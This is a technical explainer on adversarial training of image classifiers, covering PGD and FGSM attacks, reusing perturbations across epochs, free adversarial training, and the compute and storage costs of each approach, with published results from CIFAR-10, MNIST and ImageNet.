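# Reusing attacks across epochs in adversarial training

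## What adversarial training does, and why the attack is run again every epoch

Adversarial training is a way to teach a neural network to give the right answer even when someone has tampered with its input. A classifier that labels a photograph correctly will often mislabel it once an attacker has shifted every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice, which makes the photograph an adversarial example. Adversarial training generates such images during training and teaches the network to give them their correct labels. Researchers have worked on this for over a decade, mostly with image classifiers and more recently with language models, where the attacker alters a prompt instead of pixels. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, still count it among the most effective methods for making deep networks robust.

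Training goes over the same images many times, and one full pass through them is an epoch. In standard adversarial training, the training program attacks each image again in every epoch, using the network's current weights, and discards the perturbation after one use. Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020), in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, trained for 155 epochs, which means 155 separate attacks on each image. Each attack requires several extra passes through the network, so reusing perturbations from earlier epochs would save computation.

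### The objective and the threat model

The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Write θ for the network's weights, x for an input with correct label y, and δ for the perturbation, the change an attack adds to the input. The loss L is a number that grows as the network puts less probability on the correct label. Training then aims to

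```
minimise over θ:   average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of  L(θ, x + δ, y) ]
```

The attack tries to solve the inner maximisation, in brackets, by finding the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the worst case for each input instead of the input itself.

S is the threat model, the set of perturbations the attacker may use. For images, it usually contains every δ whose coordinates are all at most ε in absolute value (‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε). On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual ε is 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower every colour value in the image at once, each by up to eight levels.

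Mądry and colleagues valued this formulation because a small loss under the worst allowed perturbation guarantees that no allowed perturbation fools the network. The guarantee covers only perturbations in S, and it requires finding the worst one. Checking them all is impossible, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the corners of the allowed box alone number 2 to the power 3,072. In practice, an attack approximates the maximum loss by following gradients.

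### One step or several

The cheapest approximation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

```
δ = ε · sign( ∇x L(θ, x, y) )
```

The gradient ∇x L lists how fast the loss rises as each colour value rises. The formula pushes every colour value to its limit in the direction that raises the loss, which would be the best move if the loss were a linear function of the input. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for this to work. For logistic regression, a linear classifier, FGSM finds the exact maximum.

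Deep networks do curve, so a gradient measured at the clean image can point the wrong way eight levels further on. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and measures the gradient again after each:

```
δ ← clip( δ + α · sign( ∇δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ),  −ε,  ε )
```

Here α is the step size, and clipping moves any coordinate outside the allowed range to the nearest edge of that range. PGD-k means k such steps. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had used the same update in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), starting from the clean image. Mądry and colleagues started from a random point in the allowed box, and on CIFAR-10 they trained with seven steps of size 2/255.

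The step size limits how far an attack can travel in a given number of steps, so the fewer steps it has, the more its result depends on where it began. Suppose that raising one colour value always raises the loss. Starting from zero, its perturbation goes to 2, 4, 6 and 8 levels, so it reaches the edge in four steps, and clipping holds it there for the remaining three steps of PGD-7. From a random start at the opposite edge, −8, it would need eight steps, so PGD-7 stops at +6. Kurakin and colleagues reasoned similarly when they used steps of one level and set their number to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which is ten when ε is eight. Ten steps are enough to reach the edge from the clean image and keep the computation manageable, but crossing from edge to edge would take sixteen.

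### The training loop

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is Better than Free*, write PGD training as a short loop. With η for the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, it runs:

```
1  for each epoch:
2      for each training input x with label y:
3          δ = 0, or random values between −ε and ε
4          repeat k times:
5              δ = δ + α · sign( ∇δ L(θ, x + δ, y) )
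6              δ = clip( δ, −ε, ε )
7          θ = θ − η · ∇θ L(θ, x + δ, y)
```

Real programs process inputs in batches, but the steps run in the same order. Lines 4 to 6 are the PGD attack, which updates the perturbation while the weights stay fixed. Line 7 then holds the perturbation fixed and updates the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on the attacked input. The next batch is therefore processed by a slightly different network.

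Line 3 is inside both outer loops, so the program erases the perturbation it found for an input in the previous epoch. This is called a cold start, because the attack begins from zero or from random noise. A warm start begins from a perturbation found earlier in training (or, for a language model, from an earlier prompt). *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) contrasts the traditional method, which goes back to the original image at each new epoch, with its own method, which begins from the adversarial example saved in the previous epoch.

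Mądry and colleagues used cold starts, running PGD from a new random point each time an image came up in training. Running PGD from several random points and keeping the strongest result is a common way to improve an attack, but they saw no benefit in doing so within a batch, since the image would get a new starting point at its next visit anyway. To test how much the starting point matters, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points on each of a few test images, continuing each run until the loss levelled off. The final losses were tightly clustered, although the perturbations were about as far apart as random points in the box. A full-length attack therefore finds a roughly equally strong perturbation from almost any starting point, and usually a different one each time, but this isn't guaranteed for an attack of one or two steps.

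The finished network is usually measured by its robust accuracy, the share of inputs it still classifies correctly under a particular attack. Robust accuracy depends on the attack, so the attack has to be named with the figure. The larger CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. Single-step training can even lead to what Wong and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks but still appears to resist the single-step attack it trained on.

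### Why the weight update may hold the perturbation fixed

Line 7 differentiates the loss with respect to θ as if δ were a constant, but δ was computed by attacking the model with those same weights. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) makes this dependence explicit by writing the adversarial example as a function of the current weights, x†(θ, x, y). The full derivative would seem to need a second term for how the best perturbation changes with the weights, and computing that term would require differentiating through the whole attack.

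Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, removes that term. As Maini, Wong and Kolter state it in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), the gradient of a maximisation problem equals the gradient of the objective at the optimum. This holds because small movements of δ gain nothing at a maximum, where each coordinate is either at a point where the loss is flat or at the edge of the allowed range and can go no further. A tiny change in θ may move the best δ slightly, but that movement has no first-order effect on the loss, so only the direct effect of θ remains.

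A linear classifier makes this easy to verify. Suppose its score is w·x + b and the label y is +1 or −1, so that the margin y(w·x + b) is positive when the classifier is right. The worst perturbation, δ = −ε·y·sign(w), lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Differentiating the reduced margin, y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁, with respect to w gives y·x − ε·sign(w). Differentiating y(w·(x + δ) + b) with δ held fixed gives y·(x + δ), which also equals y·x − ε·sign(w).

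The argument requires δ to be the maximum, but PGD does not guarantee this. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that their attack finds only local maxima, and that common network components make the loss non-differentiable at some points, although the theorem assumes it is smooth. They argued that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region, so the update still makes progress against an attacker confined to that region. They also pointed out that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the weight update can be misleading when the attack's solution is substantially worse than the best one, and notes that practitioners routinely stop the attack early. The same concern applies to any scheme that uses a leftover perturbation in line 7.

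The original argument also contains an error. Mądry and colleagues derived a corollary that the gradient at any maximising perturbation yields a direction that lowers the adversarial loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, gave a counterexample in which the step raises that loss at any learning rate. The problem arises when perturbations tie for the maximal loss. As *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains their point, the inner problem can have several solutions, and the right direction depends on all of them. Suppose perturbations A and B reach the same maximal loss in a model with two weights, with weight gradients (1, 0) at A and (−2, 1) at B. A step of size t against A's gradient lowers the loss at A by t but raises it at B by 2t, so the maximal loss increases.

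Latorre and colleagues built a training method on the corrected reading, and on CIFAR-10 it gained robustness faster than PGD training in the early stages. But PGD training still did better for networks that combine ReLU units and batch normalisation, two very common components, and they say current theory cannot explain why. The case for line 7 therefore rests more on its experimental results than on the theorem.

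### Why a set of examples computed once does not last

Even where Danskin's theorem holds exactly, it allows the program to hold δ fixed for only one weight update, because the update changes θ and therefore the worst perturbation. It would take much less computation, though, to attack every training image once, store the results, and train on that fixed set for all the remaining epochs.

For a linear classifier, a stored perturbation has the signs of the old weights. Against the new weights, each coordinate still lowers the margin if its weight has kept its sign, but raises it if the sign has flipped. If the flipped weights make up a share p of ‖w‖₁, the stored perturbation lowers the margin by ε(1 − 2p)‖w‖₁. It has lost half its strength at p = 1/4, has no effect at p = 1/2, and raises the margin when p is larger. This loss of strength is called staleness, and training speeds it up because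 every update on a stored example lowers the loss at that point.

For deep networks, the best direct evidence comes from Gupta and colleagues. They trained a large CIFAR-10 network against PGD-10 with ε = 8/255, then tested the final network on adversarial images made with the weights from earlier epochs. The final network classified examples from the initial epochs almost as well as natural images. Examples from later epochs were more potent, with a sharp rise at the first cut in the learning rate, after which the weights changed little. Gupta and colleagues then trained on only natural images in the early phase. The final accuracy was comparable or better, provided that attacks began before the learning rate fell.

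Mądry and colleagues measured something close to this from another angle. They attacked their CIFAR-10 network with perturbations computed on three different networks, and recorded how often it still gave the right answer:

| Attack | Computed on the network itself | Computed on a second adversarially trained copy | Computed on a copy trained on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56.1% | 67.0% | 85.6% |
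| PGD-7 | 50.0% | 64.2% | 86.0% |

Accuracy on clean images was 87.3%. PGD-7 lowered it by 37.3 percentage points when run on the network's own weights and by 1.3 points when run on an undefended copy. The last column only loosely approximates the result for a frozen set computed before adversarial training begins, because the copy was a separately trained network, not an earlier stage of the same one.

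Training on a fixed set of adversarial examples teaches the network to resist that set. In *Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations* (2024), a network retrained on such a set withstood about 90% of the examples in it, but an attacker could still generate new ones against the network without much difficulty.

Old examples can fool a network more often than new ones. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network with FGSM on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and it misclassified 17.9% of fresh FGSM examples but 19.6% of those made on the original, undefended network. This is probably more because the fresh attack was weak than because the old examples stayed strong. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and Papernot (2017) found that single-step training curves the loss surface near the data, so single-step attacks miss stronger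 perturbations that still exist. They added perturbations computed on other models to the training data, and on the large image collection ImageNet this gave strong robustness to black-box attacks, in which the attacker cannot see the network's weights. Mądry and colleagues objected that an attacker who can see the weights still breaks such networks reliably with PGD.

Researchers were already generating new adversarial examples during training in the earliest experiments. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues trained a small MNIST network on data that included a pool of adversarial examples, and continuously replaced a random part of the pool with new ones. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that they continually updated their adversarial examples to suit the current version of the model.

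A warm start also stores old perturbations, but only as starting points, and the attack still takes its steps on the current weights before line 7 uses the result. If the stored perturbation is still mostly effective, a few steps may be enough. If it no longer works well, the attack has to undo it first, and a colour value at the wrong edge of its allowed range is then eight steps from where it should be, compared with four from a cold start at zero. Zheng and colleagues expected this problem to be worst at the beginning of training, when the weights change so drastically that perturbations from early epochs tend to be useless later.

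## Counting what the attacks cost

A warm start shortens training only if the attack steps it saves would take longer than storing and loading the perturbations. A practitioner can estimate both times before training begins.

### The cost in passes

Each attack step takes one attack pass, which runs the batch forward through the network to get the loss, then backward to get the gradient with respect to the input. The weight update takes one training pass, which does the same but gets the gradient with respect to the weights. For each batch, PGD-k therefore takes k attack passes and one training pass, while ordinary training takes only the training pass. If both kinds of pass take the same amount of compute, adversarial training takes k + 1 times as much compute as ordinary training, or about twice as much with FGSM, eight times as much with PGD-7 and eleven times as much with PGD-10. The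 k steps also have to run one after another because each needs the perturbation from the previous one, as Johnson and Rim (2026) point out in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*.

An attack pass can be cheaper than a training pass. On the way backward, a training pass computes how the loss depends on each layer's inputs and also how it depends on each layer's weights, and each calculation takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass. An attack can skip the weights. For a language model with N weights reading D tokens of text, *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) puts an attack pass at about 4ND operations. The weight gradients add roughly another 2ND, so an attack pass costs about two-thirds as much as a training pass. With c for this ratio, the model becomes:

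```
cost relative to ordinary training  ≈  1 + c·k
```

At c = 2/3, PGD-10 takes 7.7 times as much compute as ordinary training, instead of 11 times. Methods that train on both the clean and attacked inputs take a little more, since they need at least one extra forward pass.

Published timings can be used to check the model. Wong and colleagues timed three methods on CIFAR-10 with the same graphics card. An epoch took 13.08 seconds with "free" adversarial training, 25.36 with FGSM and 104.94 with PGD-7. The free method, by Shafahi and colleagues, gets both gradients from a single backward pass, so its epoch takes about as long as an ordinary one. Zheng and colleagues timed the attack and the weight updates separately. The attack took 1,813 of 2,027 minutes with PGD-10 on CIFAR-10, and 3,723 of 3,933 seconds with PGD-40 on MNIST. Johnson and Rim found that an epoch on MNIST took about 5.4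 + 2.65k seconds, where 5.4 seconds is the time for an ordinary epoch.

| Timing | Attack | k + 1 | Measured multiple of the training pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 2 | 1.9 |
| Wong and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | PGD-7 | 8 | 8.0 |
| Zheng and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | PGD-10 | 11 | 9.5 |
| Johnson and Rim, MNIST | PGD-10 | 11 | 6.0 |
| Johnson and Rim, MNIST | PGD-40 | 41 | 20.5 |
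| Zheng and colleagues, MNIST | PGD-40 | 41 | 18.7 |

The simple count works well on CIFAR-10 but overestimates by about a factor of two on MNIST, where c is between 0.4 and 0.5. Skipping the weight gradients would only lower c to two-thirds, so it can't be the whole explanation. The MNIST networks are small, so fixed overhead, such as loading images and applying the weight update, probably takes up a larger share of each training pass. Timing a few batches with one attack step and a few with ten is an easy way to measure c for a particular network.

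The attack's share of training time is a much less sensitive check, because it is close to 100% for any large k. The share was 89% on CIFAR-10, where the simple count gives 91%, and 95% on MNIST, where the simple count gives 98%. The attack also takes up most of the time on recent hardware. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) timed the fine-tuning of three object detectors on an H100, a data-centre graphics card, and found that computing the perturbations took 85% to 99% of the time per batch.

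Zheng and colleagues also say that adversarial training can take close to 100 times as long as ordinary training. This figure compares the 3,933 seconds on MNIST with an ordinary run of 39.7 seconds. But the weight updates in the adversarial run took 210 seconds, about five times as long as the whole ordinary run, so the adversarial run probably had more epochs. Over an equal number of epochs, their timings give a factor of about 19.

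### Fewer steps, cheaper steps or fewer epochs

If an ordinary epoch takes time T and training lasts for E epochs, the total is:

```
training time  ≈  E · T · (1 + c·k)
```

A warm start is meant to lower k, and so training time, while keeping the robustness of a longer attack. Taking fewer steps from a cold start saves time but loses robustness. When Zheng and colleagues went from PGD-10 to PGD-1 on CIFAR-10, training time fell from 2,027 to 435 minutes, and robust accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 47.1% to 22.3%. PGD-3 took 785 minutes and reached 41.4%.

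The model also implies a limit on the time saved by taking fewer steps. With c = 1, going from ten steps to one reduces the computation from eleven passes to two, a factor of 5.5, and the factor is smaller when c is smaller. A larger speed-up over PGD-10, such as the fourteenfold one that Zheng and colleagues claim for reuse on CIFAR-10, must therefore come partly from something other than taking fewer steps.

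Another approach is to lower c by making each step cheaper. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once*, did this with a method called YOPO, which does most of the attack's gradient work in the network's first layer. Write h for the output of that layer. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to δ is p · ∂h/∂δ, where p is the gradient of the loss with respect to h. Computing p requires a pass through the whole network, but ∂h/∂δ involves only the first layer. YOPO-m-n computes p once, holds it fixed for n updates of the perturbation, and repeats this m times:

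```
1  δ = initial perturbation
2  repeat m times:
3      p = gradient of the loss with respect to h at x + δ      (whole network)
4      repeat n times:
5          move δ in the direction p · ∂h/∂δ, with p fixed      (first layer only)
6      add the weight gradient at x + δ to a running total      (whole network)
7  update θ with the total
```

The weights don't change until line 7, so the pass in line 6 can also supply p for the next round. YOPO-5-3 therefore updates the perturbation fifteen times using about five full passes. It trains on all five intermediate perturbations, whereas PGD training uses only the last one. YOPO carries perturbations from one round to the next within a batch, but it starts with a new perturbation the next time it visits the image, so it is not a warm start across epochs.

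Holding p fixed is an approximation, since p changes as δ moves. If the first layer is a plain convolution, which is linear, ∂h/∂δ is constant too. The n updates then point in the same direction and are equivalent to a single step n times as long, clipped at the edge of the allowed range. In that case, the saving comes from taking fewer, longer steps and using the intermediate perturbations, and the extra first-layer updates add nothing further.

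On CIFAR-10 with a large network, Zhang and colleagues trained with PGD-10 in 2,713 minutes and with YOPO-5-3 in 476, a speed-up of 5.7. Robust accuracy under PGD-20 was similar, at 47.0% and 48.0%. But PGD training ran for 105 epochs and YOPO for 40. Each epoch took about 25.8 minutes with PGD and 11.9 with YOPO, so faster attacks account for a factor of 2.2 and fewer epochs for the other 2.6. The ratio of passes, eleven to five, is also 2.2. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on the intermediate perturbations may let YOPO converge in fewer epochs, in which case some of the 2.6 is also due to the method. They did not report a 40-epoch PGD run, which would have tested this.

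The YOPO experiments with TRADES allow a cleaner comparison. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked inputs. Every run lasted 105 epochs. YOPO cut training time from 633 to 259 minutes, a factor of 2.4, and robust accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 44.5% to 46.1%.

More recent work also tries to reduce computation within the attack. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) reports that much of the computation is redundant from one attack iteration to the next. Johnson and Rim replaced the search with a penalty on the network's response along directions computed from its weights and active units. An epoch on MNIST took 12.7 seconds, about as long as an epoch of training with three PGD steps. The network matched one trained with PGD-40 against very small perturbations but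 did worse against larger ones.

The remaining savings, from lowering E or T, don't depend on the attack. Wong and colleagues used a cyclic learning rate, which rises from zero to a maximum and falls back again, and mixed precision, which does part of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers. With both, PGD-7 reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in ten epochs and 17.5 minutes. The original PGD-7 code took 205 epochs and 4,966 minutes on their hardware, although it also trained a different network. Mixed precision alone modestly shortened a 15-epoch FGSM run on ImageNet, from 14.6 to 12.1 hours. Since these techniques speed up almost any training method, a fair test of a warm start has to use them in the cold-start baseline too.

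### How much space the perturbations take up

A warm start requires storing one perturbation for each training image, with one number, usually four bytes long, for each colour value. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so its perturbations take 50,000 × 32 × 32 × 3 × 4 bytes, or about 0.61 GB. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, each with 150,528 colour values at the usual 224 × 224 pixels.

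| Stored for each colour value | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Four bytes | 0.61 GB | 770 GB |
| One byte | 0.15 GB | 193 GB |
| Sign only (one bit) | 0.02 GB | 24 GB |

The CIFAR-10 store fits in the memory of almost any graphics card alongside the network. The full ImageNet store needs a solid-state drive or a server with an unusually large main memory. Random cropping can increase the storage needed. Zheng and colleagues pad each CIFAR-10 image by four pixels on every side before cropping it and store a perturbation for the full 40 × 40 padded image, which raises the total to 0.96 GB. Memory limits can also restrict which methods researchers compare. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, could not run some competing methods on larger datasets and networks because those methods needed too much memory.

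Keeping only the signs makes the store 32 times smaller, but it discards how far the attack moved each colour value. With one bit per value, the program can only restore each change as +ε or −ε, even if the change was zero. This loses nothing for values already at the edge of the allowed range, as nearly all are after a full-length FGSM step from the clean image. PGD leaves some values in between. If ε is 8 levels and a value ended at +1 because its gradient kept changing direction, the program restores it to +8, and an attack with two-level steps needs four steps to bring it back.

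Starting a single-step attack from restored signs causes a subtler problem. The perturbation to each colour value begins at +8 or −8, and a step of eight levels either leaves it there or moves it to zero, so the network never trains on anything in between. Wong and colleagues suspected that this kind of restriction to 0 and ±ε was one reason earlier attempts at FGSM training had failed. Storing one byte per value avoids the problem, because its 256 possible values divide the range from −8 to +8 into steps of about a sixteenth of a level.

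### When reuse cannot pay

Attacks can be reused only if training repeats its inputs. In a single pass over the data, every attack is a cold start and the stored perturbations are useless. A short run allows few warm starts. Over ten epochs, each image gets at most nine, and the earliest of those probably begin from stale perturbations.

The same problem arises when the program generates new inputs during training, for example with a simulator or by blending random pairs of images, because no later input matches the stored perturbation. Random crops and flips are less of a problem, since the program can apply the same shift or flip to the perturbation.

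Reusing attacks also saves no time if the attack already takes only one step. A warm start may make that step more effective, but each batch still needs one attack pass and one training pass, plus reading and writing the stored attacks.

Reading and writing stored perturbations can take longer than the attack steps they replace. In free adversarial training, Wong and colleagues needed about 34 minutes for one forward and backward pass over ImageNet on four graphics cards. Reading 770 GB in that time requires about 380 MB per second, and writing the new perturbations back requires the same rate. An ordinary hard disk is too slow, so saving a single attack step would gain nothing. A solid-state drive is fast enough, especially if the program loads the next batch while the cards process the current one. Storing only the signs of the perturbations lowers the rate to about 12 MB per second. Faster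 cards shorten the attack pass but not the transfer, so they raise the required rate in proportion. With cards ten times as fast, the full store needs 3.8 GB per second in each direction.

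## Choosing where each attack starts

Storing a perturbation for every training image is the most expensive way to avoid a cold start. An attack can also begin from a perturbation that is already in memory, left there by the batch the program has just processed. The main choices are:

| Starting point | Where the perturbation comes from | Storage on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | no earlier attack | none |
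| Uniform random noise between −ε and ε | no earlier attack | none |
| Left over from the previous batch | an attack on a different image | 1.6 MB |
| Previous replay of the same batch | an attack on the same image, one weight update earlier | 1.6 MB |
| Last epoch | an attack on the same image, one epoch earlier | 0.61 GB |

Storing the perturbations for one batch of 128 images takes 1.6 MB, at four bytes per colour value. On ImageNet, a batch of 256 images takes about 154 MB, compared with 770 GB for the whole training set.

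A warm start is matched if the earlier attack ran on the same image, and unmatched if it ran on a different one. Starts are unmatched when each perturbation from one batch is reused on the image in the same position in the next batch. A perturbation found for a truck can then become the starting point for an attack on a frog. Because batches are random, the perturbation has no correspondence with its new image, as Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*.

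Starting from a perturbation made for a different image could still be better than starting from noise. Some perturbations, called universal perturbations, fool a network on many different images. Teymourian and colleagues give this as their reason for carrying perturbations from one batch to the next.

### "Free" adversarial training

The best-known method that carries perturbations over in this way is "free" adversarial training, which Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Adversarial Training for Free!*. Because a single backward pass supplies both gradients, every pass updates the weights and also takes one attack step. A single step per batch would be a weak attack, so the program trains on the same batch m times in a row:

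```
1  δ = 0
2  repeat E/m times:
3      for each batch of inputs x with labels y:
4          repeat m times:
5              gθ, gδ = gradients of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to θ and δ
6              θ = θ − η · gθ
7              δ = clip( δ + ε · sign(gδ), −ε, ε )
```

Line 1 is outside every loop, so the program sets δ to zero only once. The first replay of each batch uses the perturbation left over from the previous batch, and each later replay uses the one from the replay before it.

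With m = 8, the first weight update on a new batch uses a perturbation that was optimised for other images. By the second update, the perturbation has had one step on the new images, and by the eighth it has had seven. The average is 3.5 steps, while PGD-7 takes seven before every weight update. The result of the eighth step is never used to train on these images, but becomes the starting point for the next batch. Each attack step is also slightly out of date, because line 7 uses a gradient computed before line 6 changed the weights.

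In line 2, E is the number of epochs that ordinary training would use. Dividing it by m keeps the total number of weight updates the same, so the run takes about as much computation as ordinary training. However, the program makes fewer separate passes through the data. When Wong and colleagues ran the original CIFAR-10 code, 205 epochs with m = 8 meant about 26 passes. Some papers report E as the number of epochs, and others report E/m. Teymourian and colleagues trained for 10 epochs with m = 8, which Wong and colleagues would count as 80.

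Shafahi and colleagues reported these results on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Robust accuracy under PGD-20 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.5% | 33.9% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.8% | 41.2% | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.0% | 46.8% | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.9% | 46.3% | 785 |
| PGD-7 | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 |

With m = 8, free training was about as robust as PGD-7 training and took a seventh of the time. On ImageNet with ε = 4/255, free training with m = 4 was faster than PGD-2 training but less robust. It took 3,016 minutes instead of 10,435, and its accuracy under PGD-100 was 31.8% instead of 36.3%.

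Raising m strengthens the attack, but the network also trains on the same few images for longer before it sees others. Shafahi and colleagues were concerned that the network might forget earlier batches. To isolate the effect of repeating each batch, they trained on unattacked images, and accuracy fell a little for small m and drastically for large m. On ImageNet with ε = 2/255, accuracy under PGD-100 was highest at m = 4 (43.4%), compared with 36.3% at m = 2 and 40.0% at m = 8.

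Free training did less well in later comparisons. When Wong and colleagues gave it the same cyclic learning rate and mixed precision as their ten-epoch PGD-7 run, it took just as long to reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. With m = 8, it needed 80 epochs, or ten passes through the data, so both methods visited each image ten times and ran eight backward passes per visit. Free training updated the weights eight times per visit and PGD-7 only once, but the extra updates did not reduce the number of visits it needed. Wong and colleagues attributed this mainly to free training benefiting less from the cyclic learning rate.

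Jia and colleagues compared free training with PGD training under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks with no parameters to tune. On CIFAR-10, free training reached 42.2% accuracy in 215 minutes, and PGD training reached 48.7% in 265 minutes. Free training took about four times as long as their 110-epoch FGSM run, which suggests that they replayed every batch eight times without dividing the number of epochs by eight. If so, free training did worse than PGD training even with eight times its usual number of weight updates. Researchers still use free training, for example in *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

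### Does free training generalise better?

Adversarially trained networks are usually much more robust on their training images than on new ones. Cheng, Fu and Farnia (2024) argue in *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training* that free training may narrow this gap. They consider two training sets that differ in only one image. If training on either set produces networks with nearly the same adversarial loss on every input, the expected gap in that loss between training and new data must be small.

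They derived upper bounds on the gap after T weight updates. Leaving out constant factors, the bounds are:

```
full inner maximisation:   (T/n)^( λ/(λ+1) )       with λ = βc
free training:             T^( μ/(μ+1) ) / n       with μ = βc · (1 + βc/m + αεψβ)^(m−1)
```

Here β limits how fast the gradients can change, c sets the learning rate, and α is the attack's step size. The gradient with respect to the perturbation always has length at least 1/ψ. For a fixed number of epochs, T grows in proportion to the number of images n, so the first bound stays the same as n grows, while the second shrinks.

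The bounds differ because two networks with almost the same weights can have worst perturbations at opposite sides of the allowed region, and the first bound has to allow for this at every update. Free training reaches its perturbation in a few gradient steps, so similar networks that start from the same point end up with similar perturbations. FGSM training from random noise has the same property, and Cheng and colleagues obtained a comparable bound for it. Any advantage therefore seems to come from limiting the attack rather than from replay.

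The theory assumes a smooth loss and a learning rate that shrinks steadily towards zero. It also compares upper bounds, and a smaller upper bound does not prove a smaller gap. The second bound may also be very loose. Cheng and colleagues measured gradient lengths as small as about 0.001, so ψ is about 1,000, and with m = 8 the formula for μ raises an expression containing ψ to the seventh power. When μ is very large, the exponent μ/(μ+1) is close to 1, and the second bound hardly shrinks with n either.

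Cheng and colleagues did find a considerably smaller gap with free training in their experiments. But a small gap doesn't guarantee high robust accuracy on new images, since fitting the training images less well can also shrink the gap. Their theory also doesn't cover unmatched starts, because the version of free training they analysed draws new random noise for every batch.

### Leftover perturbations against random noise

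Free training produces networks that resist PGD attacks, although it takes full-size FGSM steps and researchers had thought FGSM training could not produce such networks. Wong and colleagues noticed that free training starts each attack from the previous perturbation, while FGSM training starts from zero. They saw little reason why a perturbation for one batch should suit the next, so they suspected that any non-zero start would work.

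To test this, they trained the same CIFAR-10 network using FGSM with ε = 8/255 and different starting points. Each run lasted 30 epochs, and they averaged the results over three random seeds. They measured robust accuracy with PGD-50 from ten random starting points. The typical sizes below are root mean squares, calculated from each starting point and step size.

| Starting point | Step size | Typical size of a perturbation value | Robust accuracy |
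|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8/255 | 8.0 levels | 0.00% |
| Previous batch | 8/255 | 6.5 levels | 42.37% |
| Random noise | 8/255 | 6.5 levels | 44.01% |
| Random noise | 10/255 | 7.1 levels | 46.06% |
| Random noise | 16/255 | 8.0 levels | 0.00% |

The two runs at 0.00% went through catastrophic overfitting. Stopping them before the collapse gave 38.86% for the run with a zero start and 40.38% for the run with the step of 16/255.

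If leftover perturbations contained useful information about how to attack the network, they should have worked better than noise. They did slightly worse, although a difference of 1.6 points over three seeds may be due to chance. The success of free training is therefore not evidence that reusing perturbations across epochs helps. Free training starts from a perturbation computed for the same image only while it replays a batch, and those replays act like the successive steps of a PGD attack. By the time training returns to an image in the next epoch, other batches have overwritten its perturbation.

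Random noise may help simply because it makes perturbations smaller. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, calculated the typical size of a perturbation value after one step of size α from uniform noise:

```
typical size = √( ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε) )
```

With ε = 8 levels, this gives 6.5 levels for a step of 8 and 7.1 for a step of 10. A step of 16 always reaches the edge of the allowed range, so every value ends at 8 levels, as it does from a zero start.

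With the previous-batch start, a value at +8 or −8 stays there if the new gradient has the same sign and moves to zero if it has the opposite sign. A value at zero moves to +8 or −8. If the old and new signs are unrelated, about a third of the values are at zero in the long run and the rest are at ±8. The typical size is then √(2/3) · 8, or about 6.5 levels, the same as when starting from random noise with the same step.

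Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested their explanation by starting from zero, without noise, and shortening the step to 7/255. With early stopping, robust accuracy was 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for random noise with a step of 10/255 and 36.35% for a full step from zero. *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training* (2022) similarly reports 45.2% without drawing new random noise at each iteration.

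The previous-batch run is also evidence against Wong and colleagues' suspicion that FGSM training fails when its perturbations are restricted to 0 and ±ε. Nearly all the perturbation values in that run were 0 or ±ε, except at very dark or very bright pixels, but the network still resisted PGD. Andriushchenko and Flammarion went further by moving every value of a PGD-10 perturbation to −ε or +ε before training on it. This gave a robust accuracy of 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD-10 training.

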